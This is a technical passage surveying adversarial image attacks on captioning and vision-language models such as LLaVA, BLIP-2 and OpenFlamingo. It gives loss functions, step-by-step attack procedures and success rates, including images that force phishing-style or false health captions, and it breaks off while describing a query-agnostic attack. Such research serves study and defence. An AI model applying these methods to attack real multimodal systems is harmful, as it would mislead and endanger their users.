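Other attacks may not fit this pattern, because in models such as LLaVA the image vectors and the words pass through the same layers, and an attacker with access to the whole model can optimise the image for the final output. Hua and colleagues changed which input Qwen2.5-VL followed by scaling a single attention head. An attacked image might have a similar effect by changing the internal values these heads operate on, which would lower $\beta_T$. Text that overrode every unattacked image could then fail against an attacked one, even if the attacked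 image was no more convincing when researchers tested it without text.

To distinguish these cases, researchers could attack an image, measure $e_V$ from the attacked image and the question alone, and then use weights fitted on ordinary damage to predict the answer once the passage is added. Accurate predictions would mean that the attack works by supplying false visual evidence, which enough true text can outweigh. If the true answer were less probable than predicted, the attack would also be reducing the influence of the text.

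## Attacks on image captioning

When the only text is an instruction such as "Describe this image", the text evidence $e_T$ in the previous section's formula is zero, and only the model's prior preference for some sentences over others can counter a false caption. Attacks on captioning therefore measure how much damage an altered image does when the text gives no information about the image. Informative text would have to prevent this damage, but these attacks can't show whether it would.

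### Forcing a chosen sentence

*Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Show-and-Fool, an early attack that makes a captioning model write a sentence the attacker chooses. Its main target was Show-and-Tell, a model that predates large language models. Show-and-Tell's image network, Inception-v3, turns the picture into a vector, and a recurrent network writes the caption word by word, carrying an internal state from one step to the next.

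A caption is harder to force than a class label. A classifier might choose among 1,000 labels, and the attacker has to make one of them score highest. A captioning model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{40}$ possible ten-word outputs, and the attacker has to get the right word selected at every position. Many captions also mean the same thing, so an attack that only changes the original caption may produce a paraphrase of it.

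Show-and-Fool has no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises the same kind of sum as Carlini and Wagner's attack:

$$\min_\delta\; c\cdot\text{loss}(x+\delta)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

A larger weight $c$ makes success more likely at the price of a larger change. The loss uses logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. If the target caption has the word $S_t$ at position $t$, and $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ there, the loss is

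$$\sum_t \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k\neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}$$

The inner difference is the best rival's logit minus the target word's logit. If the target word "surfboard" has a logit of 6 and the best rival, "table", has 9, that position adds 3 to the loss. Once the attack has raised "surfboard" to 9.5 and lowered "table" to 8, the difference is −1.5. With the margin $\kappa$ set to 1, the position now counts as −1 and no longer affects the gradient, so the optimiser can focus on target words whose logits are still below their best rivals'.

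A second version requires only that certain keywords appear somewhere in the caption. For each keyword, it uses the position where that keyword is closest to being the model's top candidate. This can assign two keywords to the same position. If "dog" and "cat" are the top two candidates for the second word, for example, only one can appear there. Chen and colleagues solved this by adding a large penalty to any position where another keyword is already the top candidate, so that the attack places the remaining keywords elsewhere. In one example, the attack made the model caption a picture of a cake with a sentence about a dog and a cat playing with a frisbee.

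They attacked 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The targets were captions that Show-and-Tell had generated for other photographs. The attack produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of the images, and all the requested keywords for 96.0% to 97.5%. The changes were so tiny that if the average exact-caption change were spread evenly over the 299 by 299 pixels that Inception-v3 takes as input, each colour value would move by about half a level out of 255.

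Attacking the image network as a classifier worked much less well. Two standard attacks made Inception-v3 assign the attacker's label to every image, but Show-and-Tell's captions included that label, or a broader term for it, for only 22.4% of the images under one attack and 34.5% under the other. The recurrent network uses an earlier layer of the image network rather than the label, and an attack can change the label without making that layer's features resemble those of the false class.

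For transfer to a second model, Show-Attend-and-Tell, Chen and colleagues reported similarity scores instead of a success rate. At the strongest setting, the second model's captions had a single-word overlap of 0.534 with the target captions and 0.339 with its own captions for the original images. The two models' captions for the same clean images overlapped by 0.649, so the transferred attack came fairly close to the best score one could expect. However, it needed image changes about ten times as large as those in the main attack. Both models also used Inception-v3 and were trained on COCO, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated designs.

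### How the language network limits the attacker

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, fixed the words at some positions of a caption and left the others free. Forcing part of a caption was often harder than forcing all of it. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, one of their two methods succeeded for 99.3% of complete captions, 91.5% with one free word and 56.0% with three. Each word depends on those before it, so a free word that the attacker did not anticipate can prevent the model from producing the fixed words that follow.

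The same method forced the complete caption in only 44.0% of cases on Show-and-Tell. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to when each model receives the image features. Show-and-Tell's recurrent network receives them once, before the first word, and the attack succeeded less often at later positions in the caption. Show-Attend-and-Tell receives them at every word. LLaVA's language model can likewise draw on all the image vectors each time it writes a token. This access should make captions more accurate, but it also lets an altered picture influence every word.

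The 44.0% seems inconsistent with the 95.8% for Show-and-Fool on the same model. Xu and colleagues got 65.9% when they ran Show-and-Fool with a fixed weight on success, whereas Chen and colleagues raised the weight for each image until the attack worked. The trained copy of the model may also matter, since Xu and colleagues' own method reached 71.3% on the copy they used for this comparison.

Xu and colleagues also tried to force unusual sentence forms. Of their three models, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced passive sentences, and none produced relative clauses. The models had learned almost entirely from short active captions, so their priors made other forms unlikely. This limits the wording an attacker can force, but it doesn't prevent false captions in the usual style.

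### Attacking the image network alone

These attacks compute gradients through the language network, so the attacker needs its weights. The attack in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq et al., 2021) needs only the image network. It trains a generator network to output a perturbation that makes the attacked image's hidden features resemble those of a chosen target image. If the features match, a language network of any design should write the target image's caption.

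At the smallest of four perturbation sizes, Show-and-Tell gave the attacked picture exactly the target's caption in 31.9% of cases, and Show-Attend-and-Tell did so in 39.3%. At the largest size, the figures were 64.1% and 66.7%. The wide gap that Xu and colleagues found between the two models almost disappears here. This fits their explanation, because this attack does not need to pass a gradient through the recurrent network.

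Success rates were higher, between 71.3% and 95.3%, when Aafaq and colleagues accepted any caption that scored above 0.15 on METEOR, a similarity measure that gives credit for synonyms. Under that lenient threshold, a caption about a dog lying on the ground counts as a match for a target that describes a black and white dog sitting beside a bottle. Results on commercial systems also depend on the threshold. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), one attack's average success on four widely used models falls from 50% to 11% as the required similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

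### End-to-end attacks on large models

Replacing the recurrent networks with large language models did not make captions safer. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, which connects a CLIP vision encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their end-to-end attack computed gradients through the whole model. The text input was little more than the word "Output:".

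The untargeted attack used 500 steps of APGD to make a correct caption as improbable as possible. The CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.0 to 9.6 with a budget of only 1/255, and to 1.7 with 4/255. For comparison, shuffling 1,000 human captions so that each went with the wrong photograph gave an average score of 3.0. Captions under the larger attack scored lower than these mismatched captions, but some were also garbled, which lowers the score further. The result therefore does not prove that the attack systematically steered captions away from the correct content.

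Schlarmann and Hein also tested a longer text input, with four example images and their captions ahead of the picture under attack. This raised the clean score to 94.6, but when the attacker altered only the final picture, the score still fell to 11.3 at 1/255 and 2.1 at 4/255. Adding text doesn't help when, as here, it describes other pictures and carries no evidence about the one under attack.

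LLaVA-1.5 is just as fragile. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that its CIDEr score on 500 COCO images fell from 121.3 to 12.9 at 4/255 and to 6.3 at 8/255. These attacks used 100 APGD steps against one reference caption. A stronger attack at 8/255, which used several reference captions and attacked the surviving images again, lowered the score to 1.6.

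Choosing the false caption takes far more computation than destroying the true one. Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of steps in both kinds of attack on 100 images, with a budget of 1/255:

| Steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

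After 100 steps, the captions had lost most of the correct description, but the attacker's sentence appeared for only 12% of images. Success also depended on the sentence's length and content. With 500 steps at 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.7% of outputs, while a longer false claim about the side effects of vaccination appeared in 4.0%. At 4/255, these rates rose to 100% and 83.8%, even though neither sentence resembles an ordinary caption. OpenFlamingo's prior therefore gave much less protection than the narrow priors of the older models.

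Enough computation can nearly close the gap between the two kinds of attack. Malik and colleagues ran a targeted attack on LLaVA-1.5 for 10,000 steps, using 25 images with three target captions each, and its success rate approached 100%. The sample is small, but the result shows that a low targeted success rate may reflect too few attack steps rather than a robust model.

### Matching another image's embedding

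Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, brought the image-network attack to current models, with direct optimisation in place of a generator. The attacker starts with a source image $x$, an unrelated target image $x'$ and the weights of the vision encoder $f$. The attack has five steps:

1. Run the target image through the encoder and store its embedding, the set of numbers that represents the image.
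2. Run the current version of the source image through the same encoder.
3. Compute the mean squared error between the two embeddings.
4. Send the gradient of this error back through the encoder alone, and take one step of projected gradient descent that reduces the error within the budget ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run 50 times.

For an embedding of $n$ numbers, the error in the third step is

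$$L(\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i(x+\delta)-f_i(x')\big)^2$$

If the target's embedding were (0.2, 0.9) and the source's were (0.6, 0.1), the error would be $(0.16+0.64)/2=0.40$. An attack that moved the source's embedding to (0.3, 0.7) would reduce the error to 0.025. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The untargeted version needs no second image. It maximises the distance between the perturbed image's embedding and the source image's original embedding. This distance and its gradient are both zero at the start, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Zini and colleagues therefore begin by adding a tiny amount of random noise.

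The attack doesn't use the language model or the instruction, so the attacker doesn't need to know what text the model will receive. It also takes little compute, because the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success.

Zini and colleagues asked each model to describe the attacked image in one sentence. They used 1,000 random pairs of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and averaged the results of four runs.

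| Model | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

An ε of 0.05 is about 13/255, more than three times the larger budget that Schlarmann and Hein used, and an ε of 0.20 is 51/255.

The untargeted attack nearly always changed the description, while the targeted attack failed more than half the time on every model. This is partly because almost any large change to the embedding destroys the original content, but only a small region of the embedding space represents the content of a particular target image. The method also makes targeting harder than necessary because it stops after 50 steps and tries to match the target's whole embedding, whereas an end-to-end attack can use any embedding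 that leads to the desired sentence.

The untargeted attack changed Phi-3.5-Vision's description in 93% of cases, so a user would hardly call the model robust. Zini and colleagues describe it as highly robust to the targeted attack, but that attack's success rate did not rise when the budget quadrupled. This suggests that the optimisation limited the attack and that a different one might do better.

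A language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged success by comparing pairs of descriptions. In the untargeted test, it checked whether the descriptions of the original and attacked images differed in main idea, object or action. In the targeted test, it checked whether two descriptions were close in meaning. A judge that reported differences too readily would inflate the untargeted success rate and lower the targeted one, exaggerating the gap between them. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 93% to 2%, particularly as Schlarmann and Hein found the same pattern without a judge.

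### A large change to a few patches

All these attacks on large models spread a small change over the entire image. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, made a large change to a small part of it. The target was BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2, whose encoder divides a 384 by 384 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack changes 7 of 577 patches, or about 1.2% of the image, with no small limit on how far each value may move. (The image has 576 patches; the extra one is presumably a summary vector that the encoder adds.)

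The perturbation is also universal, meaning that one fixed change works on many images. Parekh computed it from 20 photographs in three stages. The first finds the patches that receive the most attention from the encoder across the photographs. The second optimises the pixels in those patches so that BLIP outputs "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. The third applies the finished patches, unchanged and in the same positions, to new images.

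On 50 unseen COCO images, the attack succeeded in 94% to 96% of cases on average, depending on the set of target words. For harmless words such as "balloon" and "pillow", the average was 94% with seven patches, 84% with five and 52% with three. Parekh describes these words as absent from COCO's training captions, which can't be true of "cake", since Show-and-Tell learned it from the same collection. But the attack also reached 94% with "colonel" and "embonpoint", which must be rare in captions of any kind.

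These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zini and colleagues, because CaptionFool optimises through the whole model and only has to produce one word, not the full content of another image. It also changes the image differently. Seven patches contain 5,376 colour values, and moving each by 73 levels gives the same total squared change as moving every value in the image by 8 levels. An 8-level change everywhere is hard to see, but a 73-level change in a few squares looks like visible noise. CaptionFool therefore shows how much a small area can influence a caption, but not that an attacker could do this unnoticed. Its white-box tests covered only BLIP.

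### Fluent captions of the wrong picture

A strange or ungrammatical caption might warn a user that something has gone wrong, and attacks on older models sometimes produced such captions. Xu and colleagues gave two example captions from an untargeted attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell, and both were ungrammatical. They concluded that captioning models had not learned grammar very well.

Large language models write fluently even when the image is corrupted, so a wrong caption now gives readers little sign that it is wrong. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein obtained well-formed captions that had nothing to do with the pictures. OpenFlamingo described a herd of horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a plane taking off as the actor Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl. The attack only pushed the model away from the correct caption, without targeting a particular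 wrong one, and the language model wrote a plausible sentence from the corrupted image vectors.

The captions stay fluent because the attack changes the image and not the language model's weights. Once the model has written "giraffe", its language training makes it more likely to continue with words that suit a giraffe. At 4/255, some outputs did break down, and one caption kept repeating "spider web". Broken output like this is a reason to distrust an image, but checking for it would miss attacks that produce fluent captions.

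## How attack damage varies with the text supplied

The attacks on captioning do not show whether a question or a description would have limited the damage. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) used the same kinds of attack on several tasks with different text. They concluded that the text in a prompt helps reduce the effects of an altered image. Their attacks did far less damage on some tasks than on others, but several things besides the text contributed to the difference.

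The three models date from 2023. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna, and BLIP-2 uses FlanT5-XXL. LLaVA-1.5 uses the vision encoder from CLIP, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use the one from EVA-CLIP.

### Similar attacks on different tasks

Every attack targeted the vision encoder alone. Cui and colleagues paired each encoder with a matching text encoder, so that the two together worked as a dual encoder and could score an image against a set of labels $t_1,\dots,t_n$. With $s$ for cosine similarity and $t_y$ for the correct label, the PGD attack maximised

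$$L(\delta)=-\log\frac{e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_y)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_j)}}$$

This loss grows as the image moves away from its correct label and towards the incorrect ones. It is computed without the user's question or the language model.

The labels depended on the task. When the task was to name the main object in a COCO photograph, the labels were phrases such as "a photo of a sheep". For caption retrieval, the correct label was the average of the text vectors for the image's five human captions. VQAv2 uses COCO photographs, so the attack again pushed the image away from the name of its main object. The other question sets had no suitable labels, so LLaVA first described the clean image in one sentence, and the attack pushed the image away from that description.

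In the normal setting, PGD ran for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. In the strong setting, it ran for 40 steps with a budget of 0.2, which leaves obvious noise in the picture. Cui and colleagues also ran APGD with the same budgets. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack too, and its changes were hard to see in both settings.

To score a caption, they encoded it as text and checked whether the most similar human caption in the whole collection belonged to the same photograph. They matched one-word object names to the nearest class label in the same way. The table shows accuracy before and after the normal PGD attack. TextVQA contains questions about writing in pictures, and POPE contains yes-or-no questions about which objects are present.

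| Task | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval | 36.6% → 13.1% | 32.3% → 1.4% | 37.8% → 1.9% |
| Naming the main object | 87.5% → 48.3% | 86.5% → 28.6% | 89.9% → 21.1% |
| VQAv2 | 78.4% → 64.4% | 66.9% → 50.6% | 76.1% → 56.3% |
| POPE | 85.6% → 73.1% | 77.1% → 62.7% | 82.8% → 64.6% |
| TextVQA | 62.1% → 51.4% | 45.1% → 38.5% | 35.2% → 27.0% |
| ScienceQA | 71.6% → 68.8% | 74.7% → 69.7% | 45.1% → 40.7% |

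InstructBLIP lost 95% of its caption score but only 26% of its accuracy on VQAv2 and 10% on ScienceQA. The other two models also lost the most on captioning, less on VQAv2 and the least on ScienceQA. Tasks that require naming finer categories, which also come with uninformative text, were as vulnerable as captioning. The supplement to the 2024 version of *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* reports that BLIP-2's accuracy at naming car models fell from 61.8% to 0.5%.

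In the 2023 version, Cui and colleagues wrote that the models had "decent robustness" on question answering. In the version published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, they claimed only that the models were more robust on question answering than on classification and captioning. Even that comparison does not account for the tasks' different text-only baselines. If POPE's baseline is 50%, LLaVA lost about 35% of the accuracy the image had added when its score fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and InstructBLIP lost about 56%. The strong PGD attack left InstructBLIP at 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

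### Encoder accuracy as a measure of damage

Cui and colleagues compared each model's drop in accuracy with that of its vision encoder. In their abstract, they report that the models' accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 8.10%, while the encoders' accuracy fell by 99.73%. The results of Carlini and Wagner's attack suggest a reason for this difference other than the text.

In its strong setting, that attack cut CLIP's accuracy at labelling the main object from 89.2% to 0.04%. LLaVA, which uses the same image encoder, still named the object correctly in 77.1% of the attacked images. The prompt was only a question about what the main object was, so the text can't have supplied the answer. The attack searches for the smallest change that works, and Cui and colleagues set its margin $\kappa$ to zero, so there was no benefit in changing the image further once a wrong label scored as high as the right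 one. A tiny shift in the image vector can change which label ranks first and still leave the language model most of the visual information. The classifier attacks that Chen and colleagues tried had a similarly limited effect on captions.

PGD and APGD damaged the models much more, but encoder accuracy still did not predict by how much. Strong APGD reduced CLIP's accuracy at matching images to captions to 0.02%, and strong PGD to 0.48%. Yet LLaVA's captions were better under APGD, with a retrieval score of 7.9% against 3.8% under PGD. Part of the models' apparent robustness therefore comes from attacks optimising a different quantity from the one the language model depends on.

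The damage also depends on which encoder the attacker uses. When Cui and colleagues computed perturbations on BLIP-2's encoder, normal PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects only from 87.5% to 82.8%, while the strong setting lowered it to 66.8%. These losses closely tracked those of LLaVA's own encoder, which suggests that the language model added little protection.

### Questions about something else in the picture

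Cui and colleagues offered two conjectures for why question answering survived better than captioning. One is that many questions concern something the attack didn't target. On VQAv2, the attack pushed the image away from the name of its main object, which may leave information about the weather or the background fairly intact.

These examples come from the strong APGD attack. LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a white aeroplane as a psychedelic pattern with a pair of Elmo figurines. Asked whether the photograph showed a sunset or a seagull, it correctly answered no to both, but it said the plane was blue. BLIP-2 described a large advertisement for "Brooklyn Eagle Outfitters" as "a bag of eagle butter", which is wrong but appears to include one word from the sign.

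On VQAv2, the normal attack reduced all three models' accuracy most on questions beginning with phrases such as "What animal", "What room" and "What colour", and much less on those beginning with "Is", "Has" or "Can". Cui and colleagues interpret the second group as mostly questions about peripheral features, and take the result as support for their conjecture.

The two groups of questions also differ in how easy they are to guess. A question that begins with "Is" usually has two possible answers, while "What animal" has dozens. Even if an attack damaged all the image information equally, the model would lose less accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that LLaVA may have guessed in some individual examples, such as when it correctly answered "Resting" to a question about why a cow was lying down, which can be answered without the picture. To separate the explanations,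 they could have compared questions with the same form, such as "What colour is the plane?" and "What colour is the sky?", or asked the same questions without the image.

The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. Asked how many giraffes were in an attacked picture of two giraffes, BLIP-2 correctly answered "two". When the question didn't name the animals, BLIP-2 called them an octopus and said they lived in the ocean. Naming the animals did not always prevent errors, since LLaVA counted zero giraffes in its own attacked version of the picture.

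### Questions the text can answer

The second conjecture is that extra text, such as the written passages in ScienceQA, supplies information the attack can't alter. This would explain why ScienceQA had the smallest losses, but the experiments include no text-only baseline.

*MM-BigBench* (2023) provides a rough estimate of how much the image helps BLIP-2 on ScienceQA. In its tests, FlanT5-XXL, a language model that receives no image, scored only 6.7% below BLIP-2. If this means percentage points and the two set-ups are comparable, the image added 6.7 points to BLIP-2's score. Cui and colleagues' normal PGD attack lowered that score by 5.0 points, about three-quarters of the image's contribution. Strong PGD lowered it by 11.7 points, so BLIP-2 would have done better without the image. The result that looks most robust in the table may therefore be one where the attack removed most of the image's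 contribution. The two studies used different prompts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The passages may not be what protects the models, because removing them in the same tests lowered BLIP-2's score by only 4.46% and InstructBLIP's by only 5.01%. Most of the accuracy must come from the question, the answer options and what the language model already knows about school science.

VQAv2 probably also has a floor, a score that models can reach by guessing from the question alone. On clean images, the three models scored between 66.9% and 78.4%. After strong APGD, LLaVA scored 44.6%, BLIP-2 40.7% and InstructBLIP 39.6%, and BLIP-2's disadvantage had disappeared. Models that were mostly guessing would be expected to show this pattern, but only a test without images could confirm that they were.

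Newer benchmarks have the same problem. In *MMGist* (2026), language models that saw only the text answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, a set of expert-level questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 image questions (46%), at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly without the picture. With five models answering, some of these answers will be lucky guesses, so the 46% overstates what any one model could do.

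### Attacks aimed at the answer

Cui and colleagues tested question answering only under attacks optimised against something other than the answers. End-to-end attacks, which optimise the image against the model's answer to the clean question, are a harder test.

Malik and colleagues ran such an attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. A single APGD run with a budget of 8/255 lowered the model's accuracy on VQAv2 from 75.5% to 26.3%. In Cui and colleagues' tests, APGD with the same budget left the 13-billion-parameter version at 67.4%. Malik and colleagues used 100 steps and Cui and colleagues used 20, so not all of the difference comes from the choice of target. Malik and colleagues' stronger attack, which they also used on captions, reduced accuracy to zero on VQAv2, TextVQA and two other question sets. Guessing from the questions alone would score above zero, so the clean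 question gave no protection even in the weaker sense.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt did not prevent this either. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (2024) tested such prompts against attacks that could change only the image. LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 83.2% to 1.1% with a budget of 16/255, and the smaller MiniGPT-4's fell from 66.3% to 3.1% with 8/255. Both final accuracies are far below what random choice among the options would give. On a test with 16 listed ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 74.3% to zero. The experiments used only questions that the models could answer correctly after writing out their reasoning.

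Instructing the model to reason before answering helped, although the instruction contained no information about the picture. Under the same attack, LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA was 57.0% with the instruction and 1.1% without it. When the researchers optimised the image to also make the model skip the reasoning and begin with its answer, accuracy fell to 22.4%. The remaining protection may partly reflect the difficulty of running the attack. Generating new reasoning at every step would have taken too long, so they computed gradients from an earlier reply and updated it every ten steps.

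All of these attacks require the attacker to know the question in advance. The gap between 67.4% and 26.3% on VQAv2 therefore partly measures how much this knowledge helps the attacker, and attacks built for unknown questions are designed to close it.

### Adding a description of the right object

The most direct test of informative text in Cui and colleagues' work uses the task of naming the main object. LLaVA first wrote a one-sentence description of each object class. The researchers then inserted the description of the correct class into the prompt and changed nothing else. In their example, the prompt for an attacked picture of sheep begins "Sheep have a head with two large, curved horns", and then asks what animal is in the image. Without that sentence LLaVA answered "None", and with it LLaVA answered "Sheep". These are the results under APGD:

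| Model | Description in prompt | Clean image | Budget 8/255 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | no | 87.5% | 52.1% | 8.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 93.7% | 72.6% | 37.7% |
| BLIP-2 | no | 86.5% | 31.4% | 2.4% |
| BLIP-2 | yes | 97.7% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| InstructBLIP | no | 89.9% | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| InstructBLIP | yes | 88.9% | 68.7% | 89.2% |

True text clearly helped every model, with gains under attack of 21 to 56 points in the normal setting and more in the strong one. But the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the description, and at least in their example, the description names the object. A model could score nearly 100% by ignoring the picture and repeating the object's name.

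By that standard, LLaVA's 37.7% is poor. For more than six out of ten strongly attacked images, the model followed the image over a sentence about the right object. The visible noise did not make it rely on the text instead.

Unlike LLaVA, BLIP-2 was more accurate on strongly attacked images than on clean ones when given the description, which makes no sense if it was identifying the object from the image. Cui and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP ignored the ruined image and repeated the description. They attribute the difference from LLaVA to the Q-Former, which they think may blend image and text in a way that gives the text more weight. That could apply to InstructBLIP, but BLIP-2 showed the strongest effect, and its Q-Former doesn't receive the user's text.

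Another possible explanation, based on the additive formula of Barua and colleagues, is that text determines the answer more easily when the image doesn't favour a particular wrong answer. In the examples of strong attacks, BLIP-2 described a parrot as an orange background with a lot of circles, and InstructBLIP described it as an orange spiral pattern. Neither description suggests another object, so the visual evidence for a wrong answer would be weak. LLaVA's false descriptions tended to be more specific. It described a doughnut as a bowl of shrimp, for example, and "shrimp" competes directly with "doughnut" as an answer. This would also explain why BLIP-2 did worse in the normal setting than in the strong one, if the smaller perturbation more often produced a recognisable wrong object. The evidence is a handful of examples, and nobody measured $e_V$ for these images.

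Inserting the description of a wrong object would have been a useful control. If BLIP-2 had named that object as readily, the 98.4% would reflect reliance on whatever the prompt contained. Such a model is protected from an image-only attack only while someone else ensures that the text is correct.

### One question for each candidate

Inserting the correct description requires knowing what is in the picture, so Cui and colleagues tried query decomposition, which needs only a fixed list of possible objects. For each candidate, they gave LLaVA the description of that object and asked whether the object was in the image. They chose the candidate for which the model was most confident. Each list had 20 classes, drawn at random but always including the correct one. The table compares query decomposition with the plain question about the main object, again under APGD.

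| Data set | Method | Clean image | Budget 8/255 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Plain question | 87.5% | 52.1% | 8.1% |
| COCO | Query decomposition | 98.4% | 67.0% | 23.9% |
| ImageNet | Plain question | 28.1% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | Query decomposition | 90.6% | 57.3% | 27.2% |

Accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures rose from 11.5% to 57.3% mostly because the plain question was a harder task, not because LLaVA became more robust. Accuracy on clean pictures also tripled. On COCO, the plain question's figures are identical to those from the earlier naming test, in which LLaVA answered freely and the researchers matched its answer to all the class labels instead of a list of 20. They do not specify the procedure for ImageNet, but a clean score of 28.1% suggests that it was the same. A free answer such as "dog" counts as wrong when the label is a particular breed, even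 though it is true of the picture. LLaVA had the same difficulty with Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, where it named 31.8% of the clean images correctly although its encoder could label 90.2%.

Comparing each method with its own clean score is fairer. On ImageNet, the plain question kept 41% of its clean accuracy under the normal attack. Query decomposition kept 61% of the clean accuracy it had above 5%, the score expected from choosing randomly among 20 options. On COCO, the same calculation gives 59% for the plain question and 66% for query decomposition, so decomposition added little there.

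The short list may account for much of the remaining benefit. The attack pushed each image towards whichever wrong labels were easiest to reach, and most of those labels were probably missing from the list. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so any given wrong class had about a 2% chance of being among the 19 wrong candidates. COCO has 80, which raises the chance to 24%. This is consistent with the larger benefit on ImageNet, which could arise even if neither the descriptions nor splitting the question helped. The researchers could have tested this by adding the same 20 options to the plain question.

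The descriptions themselves seem to have helped less with query decomposition than in the previous test. On strongly attacked COCO images, LLaVA scored 37.7% when the prompt described only the correct object, but 23.9% with query decomposition, where every candidate had a description. When the text supports each answer equally, the model has to rely on the image to choose between them.

Query decomposition also requires 20 model calls per image, and it was tested on images optimised by an attacker who did not know it would be used. An adaptive attacker with access to LLaVA's weights could lower the model's confidence in the correct object and raise its confidence in another object on the list. Cui and colleagues did not test this attack, and later methods that automatically reword and split questions also need to be tested against it.

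## Image attacks that work whatever the question

The end-to-end attacks in the previous section used the exact question the model would later receive, but an attacker often can't know that question in advance. A clean question might therefore protect the model because it differs from the one the attacker prepared for.

Early attacks on visual question answering altered an image for one particular question. If the question is "What colour is the bus?", the gradient shows how to make "red" less probable, but the resulting change may leave the model able to count the people at the bus stop. The models were small combinations of an image network and a recurrent network. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) cites Fooling VQA, an attack from 2018, as one of several that misdirected the part of the model that selects regions of the picture.

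Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, measured how much an attack optimised for one question damages answers to other questions about the same image. They used 32 photographs from VQAv2 with 50 questions each, and scored answers by their agreement with ten human answers. InstructBLIP, with the language model Vicuna-7B, scored 78.0% on the clean images. An attack optimised for one question per image lowered the score over all 50 to 57.1%, and an attack optimised for all 50 lowered it to 42.4%. The single-question attack did about 59% as much damage as the 50-question attack, so changing the question offers some protection against an attacker who prepared for only one.

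### An objective for many questions

To remove that protection, the attacker can maximise the average loss over the questions a user might ask. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of those questions and $y_t$ is the correct answer to question $t$, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(M(x+\delta,\,t),\,y_t\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

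The solution is a question-agnostic perturbation. In practice, the attacker averages over a sample of questions instead of the whole distribution. Suppose raising one colour value increases the loss by 5 units on the question about the bus, but lowers it by 2 and 4 units on two other questions. An attack on the bus question alone would raise the value, but the average effect over the three questions is $(5-2-4)/3=-1/3$, so the question-agnostic attack lowers the value. Averaging tends to cancel effects that help with only one question, while effects that many questions share accumulate.

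One image for all questions can't do better, on average, than a separate image for each:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[L_t(\delta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[\max_{\delta}L_t(\delta)\big]$$

Here $L_t(\delta)$ is the loss on question $t$. The gap between the two sides is the most that the attacker can lose by not knowing the question. The mathematics does not require this gap to be large, so its size has to be measured experimentally.

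### QAVA and unrelated questions

QAVA stands for query-agnostic visual attack. Zhang and colleagues designed it for models with a Q-Former, the module that condenses the vision encoder's output into 32 vectors. It has five steps:

1. Draw ten questions at random from the 214,354 in VQAv2's validation set, regardless of what the picture shows.
2. Run the clean picture through the vision encoder and the Q-Former with each question, and store the resulting features.
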